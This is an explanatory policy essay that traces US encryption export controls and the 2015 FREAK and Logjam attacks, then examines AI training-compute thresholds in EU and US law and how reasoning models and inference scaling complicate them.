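The Clinton administration first tried to allow longer keys in exchange for key recovery. In late 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of any key length if the product included key recovery. According to *Rules Affecting the EAR*, an official summary, companies could also export 56-bit products during a transition period if they made satisfactory commitments to the new system.

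The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) reports that in 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery commitment for 56-bit products and let companies sell stronger ones to insurers, health organizations and some online merchants. In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries it said supported terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the new policy into force in January 2000.

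The move from 40 to 56 bits kept the old premise and changed the number, so faster code-breaking explains it fairly well. It doesn't explain why the administration then dropped the limit for most buyers. If the administration had only wanted to keep the limit current, it could have chosen a number between 60 and 75 bits. The Wassenaar Arrangement countries did something similar in December 1998, when they agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption above 64 bits.

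Commercial pressure is a better explanation for the last step. Companies complained that they could not sensibly make separate products for home and abroad, and that foreign competitors already sold strong encryption. EFF cited a count of 281 foreign products that used DES. Even Verser's search program fell under the controls, so he could distribute it only in the United States and Canada. A rival group in Sweden started later, offered its program worldwide and caught up quickly. According to Tech Monitor, the National Research Council had concluded in 1996 that the controls were damaging the American industry and that the government should relax them.

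Lawsuits added to the pressure. Programmers argued that source code, the human-readable text of a program, was speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, four months before the administration announced its new policy, but other courts had upheld the controls. In Congress, bills to loosen the rules got through several committees in 1999, but two House committees approved much more restrictive versions, and none became law.

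### Export-grade encryption after the limits ended

After the old limits were removed from the regulations, many web servers and browsers still supported export-grade encryption, including the 512-bit public keys from the 1992 conditions, so that they could connect to older programs. Public keys need to be much longer than the keys discussed above because attackers have mathematical shortcuts against them, and 512 bits was already too short. By 2001, Clayton had reported that a team broke a 512-bit RSA key with 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer.

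In 2015 security researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited the export-grade encryption some servers still supported. In each, an attacker who could intercept a connection altered its opening messages so that the server used a 512-bit key, even though the browser and the server both supported stronger ones. The attacker then broke the key and could read or change the traffic.

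FREAK worked against RSA keys and relied on a bug that made browsers accept a weak key they had not requested. Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself and worked against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number for Diffie-Hellman, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and then break individual connections quickly. The remedy was to switch off the export options and make browsers refuse such short keys. This came fifteen years after most American companies had stopped needing those options.

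## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law

Officials used processing speed and key length as convenient proxies for what they cared about. In 2023, EU lawmakers and US federal officials chose training compute as a similar proxy for AI models. The EU, California and New York now have laws that use it, and a US executive order used it until January 2025.

### The case for measuring compute

Heim and Koessler defended these thresholds in 2024, arguing that training compute has several features a regulator needs. It tracks capability and cost, it is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. An outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing how the model works. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model.

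Tests of what a model can do track danger more closely than training compute does, but they require a finished model and a lot of work. The number of users also matters, but nobody knows it until after release. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as an initial filter. Under their proposal, crossing the threshold would bring a model to the regulator's attention and require its developer to study the risks, and the results would determine the safeguards. They would allow precautions based on compute alone if the developer could later drop any that proved unnecessary.

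A filter can be fairly crude, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold just has to do some paperwork and testing. It is a bigger problem if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the filter won't prompt anyone to examine it.

### Estimating the compute of one model

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

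Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ in its database of AI models, because Meta's exact token count was slightly above 15 trillion. The model is well above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and well below the US threshold of 10²⁶.

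Another method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually achieved. Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, examined both methods in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), an external study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. The compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, so the difference matters mainly for models close to a threshold. They propose that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean.

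Deciding which computation to count is harder. Suppose a developer trains two models separately and merges them. The merged model's compute could be the sum of the two, although its capabilities do not rise in proportion. Counting the full sum might therefore discourage a useful technique, while exempting merged models would give developers a reason to reorganize their training to qualify.

Training compute can understate how much a model gains from post-training. Heim and Koessler cite research in which post-training improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Yet Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took only 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU counts post-training compute, but adding so little captures almost none of the improvement, though post-training accounts for a larger share of compute in reasoning models.

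Erben and colleagues also noted in 2025 that there was no standard way to measure compute across different model designs and training methods. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's overview *AI Act* (2025), which its author has since updated.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. It must also evaluate the model,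 assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold, which it can do through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

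President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, weight security and safety test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Both numbers were provisional, because the order required the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

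California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish certain information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

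From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Heim and Koessler used much the same criteria to defend basing thresholds on compute. But the department can only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature would have to pass.

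New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a test of computing cost. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments replacing the cost test with California's revenue test.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Revenue test | Period in which duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
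| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | From August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | From January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | From January 2027 |

A compute threshold goes out of date partly because chips get cheaper, which will let smaller companies afford 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test exempts those companies from the strictest duties. It also exempts from them a company that has raised billions from investors but sells little, even if its model is among the most capable in the world.

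### Growing budgets

Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At the 4.6-fold rate that Epoch AI uses, training compute grows tenfold in about 18 months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 22 times as much.

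When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of models had passed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them, and the others included models from Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Aramco.

Other counts can reasonably differ from this one. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, though they were probably below the threshold. It also counts different versions of the same underlying model as one. It labels only nine of its 33 estimates high-precision, because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or their training data.

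For many of the others, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. The method also assumes that compute and capability are correlated, so it can't provide independent evidence that they are. A regulator that can demand the developer's own records can determine training compute much more accurately.

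### Better algorithms

A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as algorithms become more efficient, because developers can train more capable models without crossing it. If the compute required for a given capability halves every *h* months, a capability that requires C₀ today will require C₀ × 2^(−t/h) after *t* months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated, from models of 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that rate, a capability that first requires 10²⁶ FLOP requires only 10²⁵ about 27 months later, and a developer can then reproduce it without crossing even the EU's threshold. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the efficiency gain at roughly fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months and shortens the 27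 months to 20.

Even with the slower halving time, algorithmic efficiency would improve about 23-fold between December 2023, when the EU chose its threshold, and December 2026. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would then match one that took 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, about 11 times the compute of GPT-4, which was one of the few models above the threshold at the time. Better algorithms would therefore leave models much stronger than the ones the EU meant to cover below the threshold, while growing budgets would put dozens of models above it that are no longer near the frontier.

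### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that the compute thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk.

One of her main arguments is that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that had come out only seven months earlier and had more than 20 times as many parameters. By the rule above, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, or five times as much. The two developers had different data and skills, so the comparison exaggerates how much the whole field improved in seven months. But it shows that when two models come from roughly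 the same period, the one trained with more compute can be less capable.

Hooker also pointed out that scaling laws predict a model's error on text, while a regulator needs to know when a model will be able to do something dangerous. Nobody could derive the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ threshold from a scaling law. Many techniques also improve a model without adding much to its training compute, including better data, access to tools and more computation on each answer.

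Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised some relevant problems but misjudged what a threshold is for. A threshold is a filter that only has to find models worth examining, and the largest training runs are a sensible place to look for new capabilities. It does not have to rank models correctly or predict when a particular danger will appear. Erben and colleagues make a similar distinction, finding that compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well but is unreliable for any single task.

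This reply works well for the US executive order, which mostly required companies to report information. It is less convincing for the EU, where crossing the threshold also brings duties to reduce risks and secure the model, although the developer can contest the presumption. Nor does it address Hooker's point about dangerous models below the threshold. The EU can designate such a model individually, but only after someone notices it. California's law, by contrast, defines a frontier model by compute alone.

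The two sides disagree less about what regulators should do next. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the models released each year, and a broader index of risk. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update thresholds and add other measures, particularly if scaling laws stopped holding.

### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They thought the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggested that the regulator review it twice a year with help from technical experts.

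They give conflicting reasons for changing a threshold over time, as Heim and Koessler did. Better algorithms are again a reason to lower it. But society may learn to defend itself against a capability that was once dangerous, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Regulators also have limited staff, and a lower threshold would give them many more models to assess.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If the aim is to examine every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, the threshold should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train such a model.

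A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 and grew 4.6-fold a year would reach almost 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. One that halved every eight months, to keep covering the same level of capability, would fall to about 4 × 10²³. The lower figure is close to 10²³, the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ by May 2025.

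Erben and colleagues preferred a threshold that moves with the most advanced models. The AI Act supports this approach, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models. They accepted that dangerous capabilities would later spread to models below the threshold, but wanted regulators to handle this with other tools and to lower the threshold only as a last resort. This is reasonable if the other tools exist. They are needed because a dangerous capability is still dangerous after better models appear.

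On Epoch AI's projections, the proposed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have picked out the intended 10 to 20 models for only about a year. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives compute estimates for 25 models, and only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶. Epoch AI projected about 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one), and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

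For this reason, Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that would move automatically, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which six of the 25 models would have exceeded. Such a rule needs no new legislation, but developers planning a model could not be sure whether it would be covered. A leading company could also raise the threshold for everyone by publicizing a very large run, or keep it low by staying silent. A threshold based only on the size of training runs also does not account for algorithmic efficiency.

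Fixed review dates give developers more certainty, though some might time their training around them. Erben and colleagues leaned towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would publish its expectations in advance so that changes did not surprise developers during a training run. They calculated that even a threshold reviewed every six months has to allow for training compute to double between reviews.

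They also acknowledged that no threshold would work if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but admitted that a year earlier they would not have expected developers to shift as much compute to post-training as some already had.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission could have acted on this advice without a new law. In July 2025, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

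In February 2026, the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In the same note, the Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was thus more interested in correcting the compute threshold than in finding other measures to use alongside it, although other measures would help more if compute stopped being a good indicator of capability.

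Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, later published answers to common questions, including how the threshold relates to systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, 2026). The answers explained the existing rule to developers but did not change the threshold.

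EU legislators could also have changed the compute threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown's list of the main changes does not include a new compute threshold.

The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The AI Office can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations and, in extreme cases, order a company to withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

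As of December 2026, the Commission appears not to have issued a delegated act changing the threshold. Its procedure for doing so is easier than the one Congress imposed for changing the MTOPS notification level, but it has to weigh demands for a higher threshold against the growing capability, every year, of models below the current one.

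## Reasoning models and compute spent when a model is used

Compute thresholds count the computation that goes into a model before anyone uses it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, and showed that it solved more problems on a mathematics exam when it was given more computation per problem. After that, a regulator who knew a model's exact training compute could still not tell how well it would perform, because performance also depended on how much computation its users paid for.

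### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

Developers start with a pre-trained model that can already solve some problems, and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on people's preferences between answers, which developers used to train a second model to score new answers. For many reasoning tasks, automatic checking can replace those judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the technique became central to reasoning models.

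R1-Zero is the clearest example because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). A program gave points for a correct final answer or working code, and for laying out the reasoning in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

The training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn one point each, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all 16 answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

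R1-Zero went through about 8,000 rounds of this. Epoch AI reports that its score on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 10% to 71%. The training took about one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. The answers also grew longer as they became more accurate. Long answers leave room to check a step or abandon a bad approach, and training reinforced them because they were correct more often.

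R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it had the model generate many answers and combined the best with other material to make about 800,000 training examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

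### Longer chains and repeated attempts

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, it has 10,000 steps to find the answer, rather than the few it would have if it answered immediately, and each step can build on the earlier ones.

Developers can also run the model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME math exam with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. The older GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, rose only from 9% to 13% with 64 attempts.

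Voting among a model's repeated answers stops helping once the most common answer is clear, whether or not it is right. Voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics benchmark, but the gains ended before 100 attempts, according to Stanford. Repeated attempts help more when there is a reliable way to identify a correct one. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that contestants were allowed, and 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000.

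### Exchange rates between kinds of compute

OpenAI's announcement included two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used on each problem. In each, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, found that scaling up inference compute improved accuracy more than scaling up reinforcement learning compute by the same factor. Using 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times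 more inference compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about the figure of 10,000. The figure comes from a few points on graphs that OpenAI first published without numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods can also change the slope, and in one set of smaller experiments an improved method more than doubled it.

Reasoning training nevertheless brought large gains for little compute at first, because developers had done so little of it. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its highest setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, though the extra training compute was probably less than 10% of what OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the score.

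Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that reasoning training improves performance on GPQA Diamond about as much as a ninefold increase in pre-training compute. At that rate, a developer could add reasoning training to a model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would do about as well on the benchmark as one pre-trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

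These estimates are rough because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and because results on other benchmarks and models ranged from almost no gain to the equivalent of 100 times more compute. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, such as guessing where a photograph was taken.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better training and how much from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a roughly even split. Ord looked at the same pair and concluded that longer answers, with about 30 times as many tokens, contributed much more. They disagree partly about what to count as training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended reasoning switched off, and Epoch AI attributes the resulting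 gain to training.

The distinction matters for regulation. Gains from training are part of the model, and the total computation the developer reports includes what was used to produce them, even if it adds little, whereas gains from longer answers exist only when someone pays for those answers.

### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Few developers disclose this figure. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated it for three models whose developers had published enough detail. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds a figure for xAI's Grok 4, and Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports a disclosure by the programming-tools company Cursor about its model Composer 1.5.

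| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 10²⁶ | Roughly equal |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Not given | More than pre-training |

Microsoft and Nvidia needed little reinforcement learning because they first fine-tuned their models on reasoning that other companies' models had produced. Their low figures are therefore weak evidence of how much compute it takes to reach a new level of ability.

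OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute to train it, a figure that almost certainly covers only reasoning training. Epoch AI expected that, at this pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs by 2026, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reasoning training would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

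There is no public figure for the share at those three companies in late 2026, but experiments on small models give a rough indication. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are far larger, and the trend may not hold for them.

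Training compute is harder to estimate from outside when reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of it. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35% of peak speed in pre-training, but at only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers. An inspector who counted chips and hours and assumed the usual pre-training speed could overstate the operations in a reinforcement learning run about twofold.

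In an article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI described three problems with the usual way of counting training compute. Adding up all training operations treats them as equally useful, although an operation spent on reasoning training has recently improved capability much more than one spent on pre-training. The total can also leave out computation that shaped the model indirectly, such as training the reward models that score its answers or using another model to write its training data. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The EU's AI Act counts this computation, but the Biden executive order did not. The third problem is that training compute doesn't reflect the tools and compute available to a model when people use it.

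Regularly updating a threshold's number would not solve these problems, because researchers don't know how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact. The article still describes compute thresholds as useful for a first filter, as do Heim and Koessler. It also suggests research into better measures, wider testing, and rules aimed at companies or at particular uses of AI.

### Ord's analysis

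Ord first set out what inference scaling meant for governance in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025, revised October 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. The consequences depend on whether a company uses the extra inference to run its customers' requests for longer or to train its next model inside the laboratory.

When the extra computation goes to customers' requests, the developer can serve fewer of them. Suppose a company finishes training and has enough chips to run a million copies of its new model at once. If each task needs 100 times more computation to reach the advertised performance, the same chips can run only 10,000 copies. An equally capable model that got its abilities from pre-training could do 100 times as much work on the day of its release.

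A more capable system might therefore be too expensive for wide use when it first appears. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gave the example of a system that costs $10,000 an hour to run instead of one dollar. Companies could not replace many workers with it, but safety researchers could study it and governments could see it demonstrated before it became cheap.

High running costs would also make stolen weights less useful, because the thief would still have to pay for inference. In October, Ord added an exception for people who want help with a chemical or biological weapon, since they need only a few good answers and can afford to spend heavily on each. Inference scaling could increase the risk from such weapons by letting weaker models reach the necessary level.

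The same reasoning applies to compute thresholds. Research that Ord cites suggests that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Forethought's version of the essay offers a rule of thumb in the middle of that range, which can be written as:

effective compute ≈ pre-training compute × (inference multiple)^0.7

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is at half the EU threshold. With ten times more inference, it performs like a model trained with between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2.5 × 10²⁵ by the rule of thumb), all above the threshold. The user would need only two to four times the usual inference to match a model trained with exactly the threshold amount.

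According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. That performance came from reasoning training as well as long answers.

Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, though better methods keep raising that limit, and the gains are largest on problems whose answers are easy to check. Users of a larger model can also use ten times more inference compute, so the model with more training compute will often stay ahead. Inference scaling is therefore less of a problem for a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models than for one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability.

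In the February version, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. By the October version, he thought it complicated the thresholds but was not necessarily a reason to abandon them.

If companies use the extra inference inside the laboratory, the effects are quite different. They can let a model work on each problem for a long time, train a new model to produce equally good answers quickly, and repeat the cycle. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. By the end, it played at a professional level even without searching.

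The training compute count includes this kind of inference, and the finished model needs no more computation per answer than before, so the threshold works better here than when customers buy the extra inference. Ord worried that a company could improve its best model many times before releasing anything, leaving governments and the public with an outdated picture of what AI could do. As of October 2025, he had not yet seen a laboratory make the full cycle work for language models.

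### The forecasts in 2026

Ord's analysis depended on whether companies would scale inference mainly during deployment or during training, and they have done both at once. Several of his predictions can still be compared with what has happened.

Running costs have fallen faster than his account suggested. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Smaller models now match older large ones, models reach answers in fewer tokens, and chips have improved. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 100-fold increase in the cost of a task in about 22 months, and a 10,000-fold increase in about three and a half years.

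Some prices have fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025 o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at about 725-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 24-fold a year on two mathematics benchmarks. Small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so prices for real work may have fallen less.

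These figures measure how quickly an existing level gets cheaper, so they are consistent with Ord's claim that the first system to reach a new level may be very expensive. He told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect such systems to stay expensive forever. But governments would have much less time to prepare if the high price lasted two or three years than if it were permanent.

The number of copies that can be run has changed in a similar way. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly two billion agents could soon be running if they use cheap models. Cheap models are not scarce, though a new model that needs a lot of inference can still be scarce when it is released.

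Ord also expected less need for huge data centres, because many small sites can share the work of answering requests, while training benefits from having its chips in one place. That would make it harder for governments to find advanced AI by watching the largest sites. But companies have kept building very large ones. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Large data centres therefore remain a useful place for governments to look, though their construction doesn't show that inference needs them, since companies still run large training jobs.

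His prediction about unequal access has held up well. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times more for access to the version that used the most inference compute, and paying for extra reasoning has since become routine. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on provider documents collected in May 2026, which show that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all count reasoning tokens separately, and that Google lets customers choose among four levels of reasoning for Gemini 3. As prices fall, customers with less money can afford what only the richest could a year or two earlier, but by then the richest have something better.

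The prediction about internal models is harder to check because the companies hold the evidence. Developers have become more secretive about how much reinforcement learning they do, which outsiders would need to know. The legal position is also unclear. Ord read the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market. Ansari cites a later legal analysis that found the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply to inference.

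### Proposals to govern inference directly

The simplest proposal is to test models with as much inference compute as their users will have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model. But a model that stays below the training compute threshold may never undergo this assessment.

Ord considered adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, for models trained to use long reasoning. This would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, but it would complicate the rule and lead to disputes about which kinds of post-training count. Regulators could instead rely on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The AI Act allows for this, but California's SB 53 does not.

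Adding inference compute to the threshold itself would be harder, because inference compute depends on how each person uses the model, while training compute is fixed. Forethought's version of the essay explains that thresholds regulate dangerous objects, but a combined threshold would have to regulate dangerous uses.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one request, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. However, a limit on single requests is easy to get around, because an AI agent may make hundreds of requests to complete one task, and the total reasoning can be very large even if each request is small. Records of reasoning are useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

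Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and rated how close each was to practical use. Providers already sell the technology behind 15 of them, including token counts for each request, identity checks on account holders, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and controls on where a request runs. They need these for billing and preventing abuse, so a regulator could require them fairly soon. The less mature ideas are mostly ways to prove what happened, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such proofs still take far too much computation for large models.

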